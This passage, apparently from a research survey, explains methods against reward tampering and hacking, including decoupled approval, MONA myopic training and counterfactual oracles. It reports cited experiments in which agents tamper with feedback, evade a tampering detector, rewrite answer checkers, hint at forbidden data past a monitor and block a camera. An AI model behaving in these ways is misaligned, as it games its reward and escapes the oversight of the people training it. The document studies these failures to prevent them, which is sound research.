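Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's 2012 proposal to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. An agent that has covered its lens still needs an accurate record of where the diamonds are to predict what it will see once the lens is clear. But the reward function must be able to read those beliefs. If further training changes how the agent encodes them, the pair of numbers that used to mean "probably a diamond" might come to mean "probably a rock", and the same reward function would encourage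 the opposite behaviour.

### Decoupled approval

Everitt and colleagues describe principles for designing agents and leave practical algorithms largely to later work. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that needs only a small change to ordinary training. An overseer rates actions by how useful they expect each one to be, a rating called *approval*. The algorithm then trains the agent on each action using only that action's rating.

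At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating. If the agent carries out an action that tampers with the rating, the corrupted rating usually applies to a different action.

Uesato and colleagues give an example with two actions. The overseer's true approval is 1 for the honest action and 0 for tampering, but carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. Suppose the policy currently chooses each action half the time. In the standard policy-gradient update, a rating for the honest action then moves the policy toward honesty by half the rating, and a rating for tampering moves it the other way by half the rating. (The unit is the log-odds of choosing the honest action, before multiplying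 by the learning rate.)

| Action taken | Action asked about | Rating received | Change in favour of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1 | +0.5 |
| Honest | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest | 11 | +5.5 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | −5 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average change is +0.25, the same as if tampering had no effect on ratings. If the agent always asked about the action it took, only the first and last rows could occur, the average would be −2.25, and training would favour tampering.

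The same cancellation works for any policy. Write δ(k) for the true approval of the action asked about, k, and c for the corruption caused by the action taken. The expected update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

Here π(k) is the probability of choosing k, and ∇log π(k) is the direction that makes k more likely. Because the two actions are independent, the last term splits into two factors. One contains the corruption. The other, E[∇log π(k)], is always zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so their changes cancel. The bonus therefore cancels even if the overseer doesn't recognise the tampering.

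The effect of tampering cancels only on average. In the table, tampering replaces changes of +0.5 and 0 with +5.5 and −5, so individual updates become much noisier.

Independence can also fail over the course of training, even though the two draws are independent at every step. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value, and the policy changes as the estimates do. When the policy happens to favour tampering, the agent is more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering, so questions about tampering coincide with inflated ratings. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to answers about actions that the agent rarely asks about. In 98 of 100 runs of the two-action example from random starting points, the corrected algorithm favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time. The same was true of 15 runs without the correction and none without decoupling.

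### Tests in a simulated world

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulation for testing such agents, in which the distance between two blocks represents the reward or rating. The agent can change this feedback by pushing the blocks or picking them up, whereas most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't alter.

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple is worth 10 but ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small apples first. The large apple is behind a door that opens only when the agent stands on a sensor. Uesato and colleagues scored agents by the true value of the apples they collected. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read from the blocks ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

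The experiments compared decoupled agents with agents that asked for ratings of the action they took, using both policy gradients and Q-learning. The ratings came from a neural network that had learned the task with secure rewards and was not designed to penalise tampering.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
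| Ordinary, with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is a rough estimate of how often tampering happens as a side effect. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

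Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning did not depend on decoupling, however. Approval agents without it tampered much less than the ordinary agent, because training each action only on its own rating gave them no reason to seek out the blocks. They picked up a block when gathering apples took them next to one, and decoupling removed the incentive to do so. In a second task, where the rating network had learned to avoid tampering, the approval agents tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes with or without decoupling, while the ordinary agent tampered in 68%.

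The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples. It lowered the agent's reward when it suspected tampering and ended the episode if it put the probability above 50%. On an ordinary agent that had not trained against it, it caught every episode with tampering. An agent that did train against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. (The difference between 78% and 84% in the table means little, since ordinary agents' rates varied by about 20% between runs.)

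These results are averages of two training runs, and the approval agents trained for roughly 100 million steps in each. People could not rate that many actions, and decoupling makes each rating harder because the overseer has to judge an action that the agent may never carry out. Uesato and colleagues assume accurate approval and leave the problem of obtaining it to others.

### When the corruption depends on the question

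The cancellation works only if tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, and it doesn't strictly hold in REALab either. It fails when an action specifically raises its own ratings, such as when an assistant persuades its overseer that persuasion is good. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing".

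Suppose that tampering in the two-action example adds 10 only to ratings of tampering, and that the agent tampers with probability p. Questions about the honest action now always get a rating of 1. Questions about tampering get 10 if the agent is tampering then and 0 otherwise, for an average of 10p. Training favours honesty when 10p is less than 1, so an agent that starts out tampering less than 10% of the time will, on average, learn to tamper even less, while one that starts above 10% will learn to tamper more. Without decoupling, training would favour tampering from any starting point, because tampering would be rated 10 and honesty 1.

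Decoupling therefore still helps if tampering is rare at the start. Uesato and colleagues suspect something similar protected their agents in REALab, but have no proof. Nothing can help if tampering replaces every rating with the same number, because the ratings then contain no information about what the overseer wants.

### Tampering by language models

Language models often work in an environment that contains the program that scores them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another, and let them edit both. Two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the other models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to be cheats, before applying reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went on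 to cheat on 96% of the puzzles, almost always by rewriting the checker to accept anything, while Llama-3.1-8B still didn't cheat.

The habit carried over to ordinary programming problems, where the model had no checker to rewrite. Among solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated, for example by copying expected answers into the code, rose from 3% to 38%.

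Penalties worked better here than in REALab, reducing cheating on the puzzles to below 20% while the model's real performance kept improving. This is because cheating on these puzzles requires editing a file, so comparing the files before and after reveals every case. Where such a check exists, developers can often prevent the tampering. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which studies models that replace real tests with ones that always pass, notes that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than the intervention it proposes.

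An agent can also tamper with what the reward function observes. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted nine older gridworlds to text, not including rocks and diamonds. In one, the agent waters tomatoes but can also corrupt the observations that determine its reward. GPT-5-mini's observed reward there averaged 13.26, but its true score was 3.41. When they trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, the gap between observed and true scores generally widened.

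The prompts didn't explain the task, so it is hard to tell tampering from confusion. Confusion can also make a model look safe. In a gridworld that tests whether agents resist interruption, one model scored well because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

Developers can't restrict a model's access to its reward mechanism when the model's own judgement supplies the reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models to do a task and then grade their own work. The grade was the reward in one condition, while in another the reward came from an external measure of quality. On summaries, models rewarded by their own grades overstated the quality of their work by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.55 when the grade didn't affect the reward. Separating the grade from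 the reward thus removed some of the inflation, and the rest looks like ordinary overconfidence. But this remedy requires an external measure that the model can't influence, and developers turn to self-grading when they lack one.

None of these language-model studies tests current-reward optimisation, counterfactual rewards or decoupled approval itself. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues tried a method they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten text. The data were synthetic, and a model that knew the nationality could get every decision right. The researchers rated each rewritten application by having a frozen model make the loan decision, and used the resulting score as approval.

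The model being trained learned to hint at the nationality through the tone of its summary, making the same finances sound better or worse, and this swayed the frozen model's decisions. Decoupled approval would not have rated the summary by its effect on those decisions, because its overseer judges a proposed action without seeing what it leads to. For a coding agent, the overseer would have to judge a program without relying on the results of running it, which rules out the automatic tests that supply much of the reward in current training.

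## How can an agent be trained not to plan for the distant future?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward trains both the latest action and the earlier actions that led to it. This lets an agent learn long plans, including plans that nobody else understands. A developer can stop rewards from training earlier actions and instead train each action on an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. The agent then has reason to follow a long plan only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

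### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. His example has an overseer called Hugh and an AI system called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur plays the move that Hugh would consider best, even if a stronger player would see a better one. The quality of Arthur's decisions therefore depends on whichever of the two is less able.

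Christiano accepted this drawback because he expected mistakes to do less damage. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide the problem from them. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur only does a half-hearted job, and Hugh can notice and correct this.

Hugh's ratings need to reflect what is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur drives across, because that is 99% likely to be the best action. To prevent this, Hugh could rate driving onto a collapsing bridge far below taking a needless detour.

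Later researchers moved the idea from the agent's decisions into its training. In 2020, decoupled approval used ratings of single actions to prevent tampering. From 2022, researchers also rewarded language models for individual steps in their solutions to maths problems, a practice called process supervision. In January 2025, Google DeepMind published *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, traces the idea to Christiano in a discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' post introducing the method.

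### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards,

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

MONA trains it to choose the action that maximises

r₀ + A₀,

where r₀ is still the immediate reward and A₀ is the overseer's approval of the current action. The agent still goes on to earn r₁ and r₂, but each of these trains only the action that earned it. In practice, the developer lets the agent finish a task, cuts the record into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each, and runs the usual training algorithm.

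Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two sources of foresight. In ordinary training, foresight comes from the optimisation, which strengthens any sequence of actions that leads to a high total reward. In MONA, it comes from the reward, because the overseer gives more approval to actions that seem useful for later steps. An agent may learn to read a manual before starting a repair, provided the overseer expects reading it to help.

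In a hypothetical example, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer slightly prefers thorough tests, but less thorough tests are easier to pass.

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Ordinary score for the choice of tests | MONA score for the choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

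Ordinary training favours easy tests and MONA favours thorough ones, even with the same rewards. If the overseer ignored thoroughness and gave both kinds of test a 1, MONA would favour neither.

### Which incentives disappear

In the causal influence diagram for ordinary training, an action affects the immediate state, which affects the next state, and so on. Each state also affects its own reward, and all the rewards count towards the action's score. The agent therefore has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count towards the score. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has a control incentive on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, but on nothing later.

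An agent trained with MONA can therefore still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is, but not by setting up a later action to receive undeserved approval.

Two further theorems concern how well an agent trained this way can perform. If the approval equals the expected later reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds an equally good policy. If the approval equals the expected later reward under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, whereas an imitator would only copy the expert's action.

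However, both theorems measure success by the reward function. If that function is flawed, the policy that maximizes it may be a hack, and approval computed from that policy would teach the agent to hack. MONA's safety therefore depends on approval that reflects the overseer's own understanding of what is useful.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Both methods received the same feedback, including a reward for each step, and differed only in that MONA did not use later rewards to train earlier actions. This restriction distinguishes MONA from process supervision, in which the developer may reward every step and still let later rewards influence earlier steps.

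The first task resembles the example above. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a description of a programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote a program. A frozen copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The program's reward was the fraction of the ten tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

The researchers trained ten agents with each method. The ordinary agents scored higher on their own tests but did worse on a separate set of good tests not used in training. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent that had to sort a list of numbers wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list.

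The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to be a bad programmer and let training improve it. They think this subtly affected what the agents tried. Both kinds of agent tried easy tests during training, but only the ordinary agents learned to rely on them.

The second was the loan task described earlier, in which the agent decides from a rewritten application that should leave out the applicant's nationality. In the generated data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the rewritten text. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

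Across five runs of each method, MONA agents scored close to 0.4. Ordinary agents scored higher because they learned to pass on the forbidden information despite the monitor. To confirm this, the researchers changed the nationality on each application but kept everything else the same, including the decision that counted as correct. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely changed.

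The third task allows longer plans. On a four-by-four grid, an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to earn the reward only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

For this task, the researchers computed perfect approval from a policy that pushed in one box as intended. They varied the *optimisation horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards train the current action. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent did not learn to block the camera. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block it.

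They also added random errors to the approval. The larger the errors, the longer the horizon the agent needed to do the task well, but even with large errors the agent performed well at some horizons without hacking. Without any approval, a short-horizon agent often failed to do the task at all.

MONA might have worked only because its agents never discovered the hack. To check, the researchers started training from an agent that always blocked the camera. With MONA, the agent stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed.

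An attempt at a fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, but under both ordinary training and MONA they settled on bidding up to their limits, so there was no hacking for MONA to prevent.

### When approval depends on outcomes

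Letting the overseer see what an action leads to, in order to improve its forecasts, can bring the hacking back. It returned in the variant described earlier, where Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a frozen model's loan decisions, even though training was still myopic.

This happened because the approval now depended on the second model's decision and was no longer only a forecast. Freezing that model prevented the agent from coordinating with its own later behaviour, but the agent could still learn to influence the frozen model. In the causal influence diagram, a path now ran from the rewritten text through the frozen model's decision to the approval, which restored a control incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

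The main loan experiment shows the same effect. The researchers gave a frozen model the applications that an ordinary agent had rewritten. Early in training, the frozen model's decisions were not much worse than the agent's own, so the first hack needed little coordination between the agent's two steps. Later, the agent's decisions became clearly better than the frozen model's, which shows that the hack had come to depend on coordination.

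The paper describes six ways of building approval, here in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Predict how well they could finish the task themselves after the action | Very safe, but the agent learns only steps that the overseer could make use of |
| Predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does | The overseer need only judge a plan, not carry it out |
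| Ask a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | The forecaster may expect a high reward without mentioning that it will come from a hack |
| Finish the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and use the result | The agent may begin a hack and nudge the overseer into completing it |
| Let the agent finish the task in a simulator, and use the result | Prevents only hacks that rely on something the simulator leaves out |
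| Let the agent finish the task in reality, and calculate approval from the final reward | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. The frozen model in the loan variant is an example of the fourth option.

The third option, prediction markets, is harder to classify. Farquhar and colleagues list them among the acceptable sources of approval, since a market can produce a forecast without anyone carrying out the action. But traders could correctly guess that a strategy will earn a high reward even if none of them understands how. In the discussion of the post, the MONA researchers agreed that one could then no longer say that individual people understand the agent's strategy.

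The overseer may still be able to use some feedback. For an agent that operates a computer, Shah would let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that a click opens. He expects this to prevent many simple mistakes at little risk. If the overseer wrongly approves of a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, the overseer can approve of going back at the next step. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

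### Replacing perfect approval with a learned model

In the camera task, the researchers could compute perfect approval because they already knew the right policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from models that had to learn to recognise good and bad behaviour. One model predicted the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted the probability that it would lead to hacking, and approval was the first probability minus the second.

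| Training | Episodes with hacking | Episodes with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released, so they are not a new replication. Heath trained the agent in the last row for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath's experiments with learned approval lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps. None of the agents in them went back to frequent hacking, but most failed at the task instead.

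An agent that rarely manages to push a box into the hole has little opportunity to do it twice, so the 0% is only weak evidence of safety. Heath acknowledges this and notes that most of the results come from single runs and that the models supplying approval were very simple. With more training, such an agent might learn either the task or the hack.

Heath's method also requires examples of hacking to train the second model. A developer who can already label hacks has other options, such as penalising them. In the two language-model tasks, by contrast, MONA prevented hacks that its overseers had not learned to recognise.

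### Hacks that take one step

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one action. In some versions of the programming task, the agent wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long programs, not the short horizon, removed the incentive to do this. Flattery is another example, because a flattering reply can earn a high rating at once. Chatbot developers usually train on ratings of individual replies, which is already myopic.

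Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step hacks are usually easier to detect and less dangerous than multi-step ones. A long plan gives the agent more ways to undermine the evaluation and can lead to situations that no overseer has seen. The argument depends on the size of a step, which the developer chooses. A step could be one reply in a conversation, one request to a website or a hundred mouse clicks.

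The researchers recommend keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and smaller, by a safe margin, than any step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. A weak agent's steps could be quite long. A strongly superhuman agent might do serious harm very quickly, and the researchers don't know how short its steps would have to be.

Lengthening the horizon is another way to trade safety for performance. In a version of the camera task where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it could be trained with a longer horizon without learning to hack. A developer could choose a safe horizon this way if they knew how many steps the shortest hack would take, but in practice they would have to guess conservatively.

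A horizon of more than one step also doesn't fully exclude rewards beyond it. Suppose each action is trained on two rewards, the first action on r₀ and r₁ and the second on r₁ and r₂. Because r₁ depends on the second action, r₂ indirectly influences the first. Longer horizons don't always improve performance either. In one small example from the paper, an agent with a one-step horizon happens to reach a total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

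A myopic agent could carry out a long hack through the same kind of luck, if every step happened to look good to the overseer. An agent could also have goals that its developers did not intend, and choose an action now that commits it to pursuing them later. MONA gives it no incentive to do this, but doesn't rule it out. Farquhar and colleagues consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than ones that training searches for, since long plans that look good and turn out badly are hard to find by chance.

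### Good plans that no overseer would foresee

MONA also excludes excellent strategies that look wrong in advance. AlphaGo's baffling 37th move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. If the reward function is accurate, as it is in Go, losing such strategies brings no benefit.

The agent can still do things that its overseer could not. It may work faster, or come up with a new idea and explain it well enough to win approval, though such explanations also give it another way to mislead the overseer. In the loan task, the agent's decisions improved even though the model monitoring it was the same model as the agent before training. But part of the agent's feedback came from the correct decisions in the data, so this does not show how far a model can improve from its own approval alone.

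Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because it lowers performance and hacking by those systems did little damage. They advised developers to monitor for hacking first. They made an exception where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable, because ordinary training against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to evade the monitor. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

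Developers still train agents on final outcomes. *T1* (2026) describes a method for training agents to do long tasks in a computer terminal. The method gives no reward for individual turns and trains every action on the final reward. That reward depends on how many tests the agent passes, which can encourage it to prolong its work just to pass more. To counter reward hacking, the developers remove exploitable tasks before training, adjust the reward and watch for runaway growth in the number of turns.

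Rewards for intermediate steps are also common in current research, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, cites many methods for providing them. These methods match MONA only if they don't use later rewards to train earlier steps and don't base step rewards on how the task turned out. Many developers want step rewards for the opposite purpose, to help the agent work out which early actions led to success.

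### Ngo's arguments against myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training had clear drawbacks but no clear safety benefits. A developer can train a Go program by rewarding it for winning, whereas myopic training would require an overseer who knows the value of each move. Ngo thought this requirement would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. Similarly, an overseer can judge a speech more easily after seeing how the audience reacts than from a draft.

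Ngo then showed that myopic and ordinary training can favour exactly the same behaviour. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in state s, and let s′ be the next state. An ordinary agent will choose the actions with the highest approval if its reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. Suppose there are two steps left, γ is 1, and the overseer gives the first action 5 and the best second action 3. The rewards are then 5 − 3 = 2 and 3, which add up to 5, the approval of the first action. An ordinary agent that maximises the total therefore ranks first actions just as a myopic agent would.

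Myopic training doesn't necessarily produce short-sighted thinking. If the overseer approves of actions because of the effects they will have years later, the agent may have to think years ahead to predict what the overseer will approve of.

Shah accepted these points but still saw an advantage in myopic training. Because the converted reward builds the overseer's judgement into every step, it gives the ordinary agent no new incentive to cause a catastrophe. But developers normally write simpler rewards, and a small error in one of those can make a disastrous plan optimal, because power is useful for almost any goal. A small error in approval is less likely to do this, since the overseer would have to approve of the steps along the way. Shah's example was an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to drive in circles, which a person judging each action would not have approved.

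Ngo answered that a person giving ordinary rewards would also have noticed the boat. On harder tasks, he expected overseers to judge actions by predicting their consequences, because people often have no other way to know an action's value. An overseer would then approve of gaining power if it would help bring about a good outcome. Shah thought people often judge actions by habits and rules instead, and hoped that AI assistance would keep overseers more capable than the agents they train.

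They also disagreed about manipulation. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda in it may sway the overseer, who then gives the first paragraph more approval. If the prediction is too vague for that, Ngo doubted it would be good enough to train a skilled novelist. He compared this to building a rocket, where an overseer would have to know months in advance which nuts and bolts the rocket will need.

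The loan variant supports part of this argument. Once the approval reflected what a later model did with the text, the agent learned to influence that model. Ngo had suggested that an overseer could watch a whole task before rating each action, and acknowledged that this would leave more room for manipulation.

The main experiments support Shah's side, because agents trained with a one-step horizon did not learn the hacks that ordinary agents learned from the same imperfect feedback. But the overseer needed little foresight in these experiments, since it only had to check whether tests were correct or whether a text mentioned nationality. In the camera task, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already solved the problem. None of the experiments tested the harder case Ngo had in mind, where an overseer has to recognise the early steps of a long and unfamiliar plan.

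Ngo also doubted that myopia would do much to prevent tampering. He thought an agent would rarely discover by chance how to alter its training process, so one that altered it would already have intended to. Some of the models in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments learned to rewrite the program that checked their answers, but that program was in a file they could edit, and Ngo had assumed developers would take at least basic precautions.

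## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in what its predictions cause?

An AI system that only answers questions may still need an exclusion, because people act on its answers. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads, and a forecast of high inflation can lead people to buy early, which pushes prices up. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for this effect in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a shift in the data caused by using a predictive model. If training rewards accuracy, a system can raise its score either by forecasting better or by making the world easier to forecast.

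### A forecast that makes itself true

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the real probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

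The second term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts is exactly right once the newspaper publishes it. Only 10% and 90% are stable. Publishing 50% lowers the real probability to 47.6%, and publishing 70% raises it to 71.8%, so a newspaper that kept updating its forecast would drift away from 60% toward 10% or 90%.

Suppose the system's penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if there is a run and 0 otherwise. This is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster that can't influence the outcome does best on average by reporting what it believes. This forecaster can influence the outcome, with the following results.

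| Published forecast | Real probability of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same penalty, although the bank probably survives one and not the other. The 60% forecast is just as honest, but its penalty is much higher because the outcome is less certain. The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. It overstates the probability of a run by about five percentage points, but it makes a run so likely that the penalty falls to 0.054. The score doesn't take the bank's survival into account, so the system gains from the run only because a nearly certain event is easy to predict.

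### What a better scoring rule can achieve

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this in general. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who can't influence the outcome scores best only by being honest. For every such rule, there are situations in which only one forecast would be self-fulfilling, but a different forecast scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast that isn't at an extreme is almost never self-fulfilling.

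Even weak influence can cause sizeable errors. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models a forecast that pulls the real probability part of the way toward itself. Suppose the forecast pulls it a fifth of the way, and the event would otherwise have a probability of 87.5%. An honest forecast of 87.5% has an expected penalty of 0.109. A forecast of 100% raises the real probability to 90% and has an expected penalty of 0.1, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. The resulting error of ten percentage points is the largest that Oesterheld and colleagues' bound allows for this scoring rule and degree of influence.

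Chan also considers auditing forecasters and fining them for dishonest forecasts. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster almost always still gains from some exaggeration, however large the fine, because an audit is very unlikely to catch a small exaggeration. Paying the forecaster a flat fee and fining dishonesty would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but Chan doesn't see how to impose such a fine on an AI system.

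If there are only two possible outcomes and the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence, special scoring rules can make the error as small as the designer likes. However, the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the forecast is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. These rules also still favour either the highest or the lowest self-fulfilling forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

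When a forecast influences a decision, it can help to ask for a separate forecast for each option. If a forecast of many Covid-19 cases prompts social distancing that prevents them, and a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and many cases, neither forecast can be right. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, ask for one forecast with distancing and one without, which can both be right because the forecasts affect cases only through the decision about distancing.

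Ordinary scoring rules still fail here. They score only the forecast for the option that people choose, and the forecasts influence that choice. One solution from Boeken and colleagues is to score the gap between the forecast and the real probability, so that an honest forecast gets a perfect score however uncertain the event is. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would then score equally well. But one yes-or-no outcome is not enough to estimate the squared gap without bias, and a bank may have only one run.

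A developer can also change the training instead of the score. In one method that Oesterheld and colleagues discuss, the developer observes what happens after a forecast, treats those results as fixed (as Taylor's formula does with the excluded channel), and trains the next forecast to fit them. The forecasts settle on a self-fulfilling value, though the system has no incentive to prefer one such value over another. The newspaper's forecast would fall to 10% if it started at 50%, but rise to 90% if it started at 70%. In that second case the bank would probably fail, even though no one had rewarded the system for causing a run.

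### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A *counterfactual oracle*, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, avoids the incentive by forecasting what would happen if nobody saw its answer. (An oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions.)

The oracle first writes its answer. A random event that it can't influence then decides whether to erase the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle's episode ends with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and gives the oracle its reward. Let I be 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and let S be a proper score for answer o and outcome F. The reward is

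I × S(F, o).

Suppose the chance of erasure is 1%, the score is 1 minus the squared error, and the bank has a 20% chance of a run if nobody sees a forecast. An answer of 20% would score 0.84 on average after an erasure, so its expected reward is 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084. An answer of 100% would average only 0.2, for an expected reward of 0.002. If people read the answer of 100%, it would probably cause a run, but the oracle gets no reward when its answer is read. The oracle therefore does best by answering 20%.

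With this protection, the oracle gets feedback on only one question in a hundred on average, so collecting 500 scored answers takes about 50,000 questions. Users get no answer when it is erased. They can't simply ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer.

The answers people read may also be inaccurate. If the newspaper publishes the oracle's 20%, the formula above gives a real probability of 15.8%. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this problem by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict 6 for a company that would have earned 6, but publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8.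 The network's error fell to zero for erased predictions but stayed above zero for published ones.

A counterfactual oracle is better suited to warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prompt them to act and so turn out to be wrong. It also proposes a version that erases answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. No real answers are lost, but the system needs a model good enough to work out what would happen if they were.

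The oracle isn't useful for questions whose answers nobody can check after an erasure. For example, it can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone will test the treatment without having read the prediction. A plan or a design poses a similar problem if its value depends on someone carrying it out.

For some of these questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose an oracle that picks from a short list of answers its users consider safe. It could recommend a research project and earn a reward based on how much better that project does than one chosen at random. People read every answer, so the oracle can still earn more reward from a self-fulfilling one. Its safety depends on the list, and two answers that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

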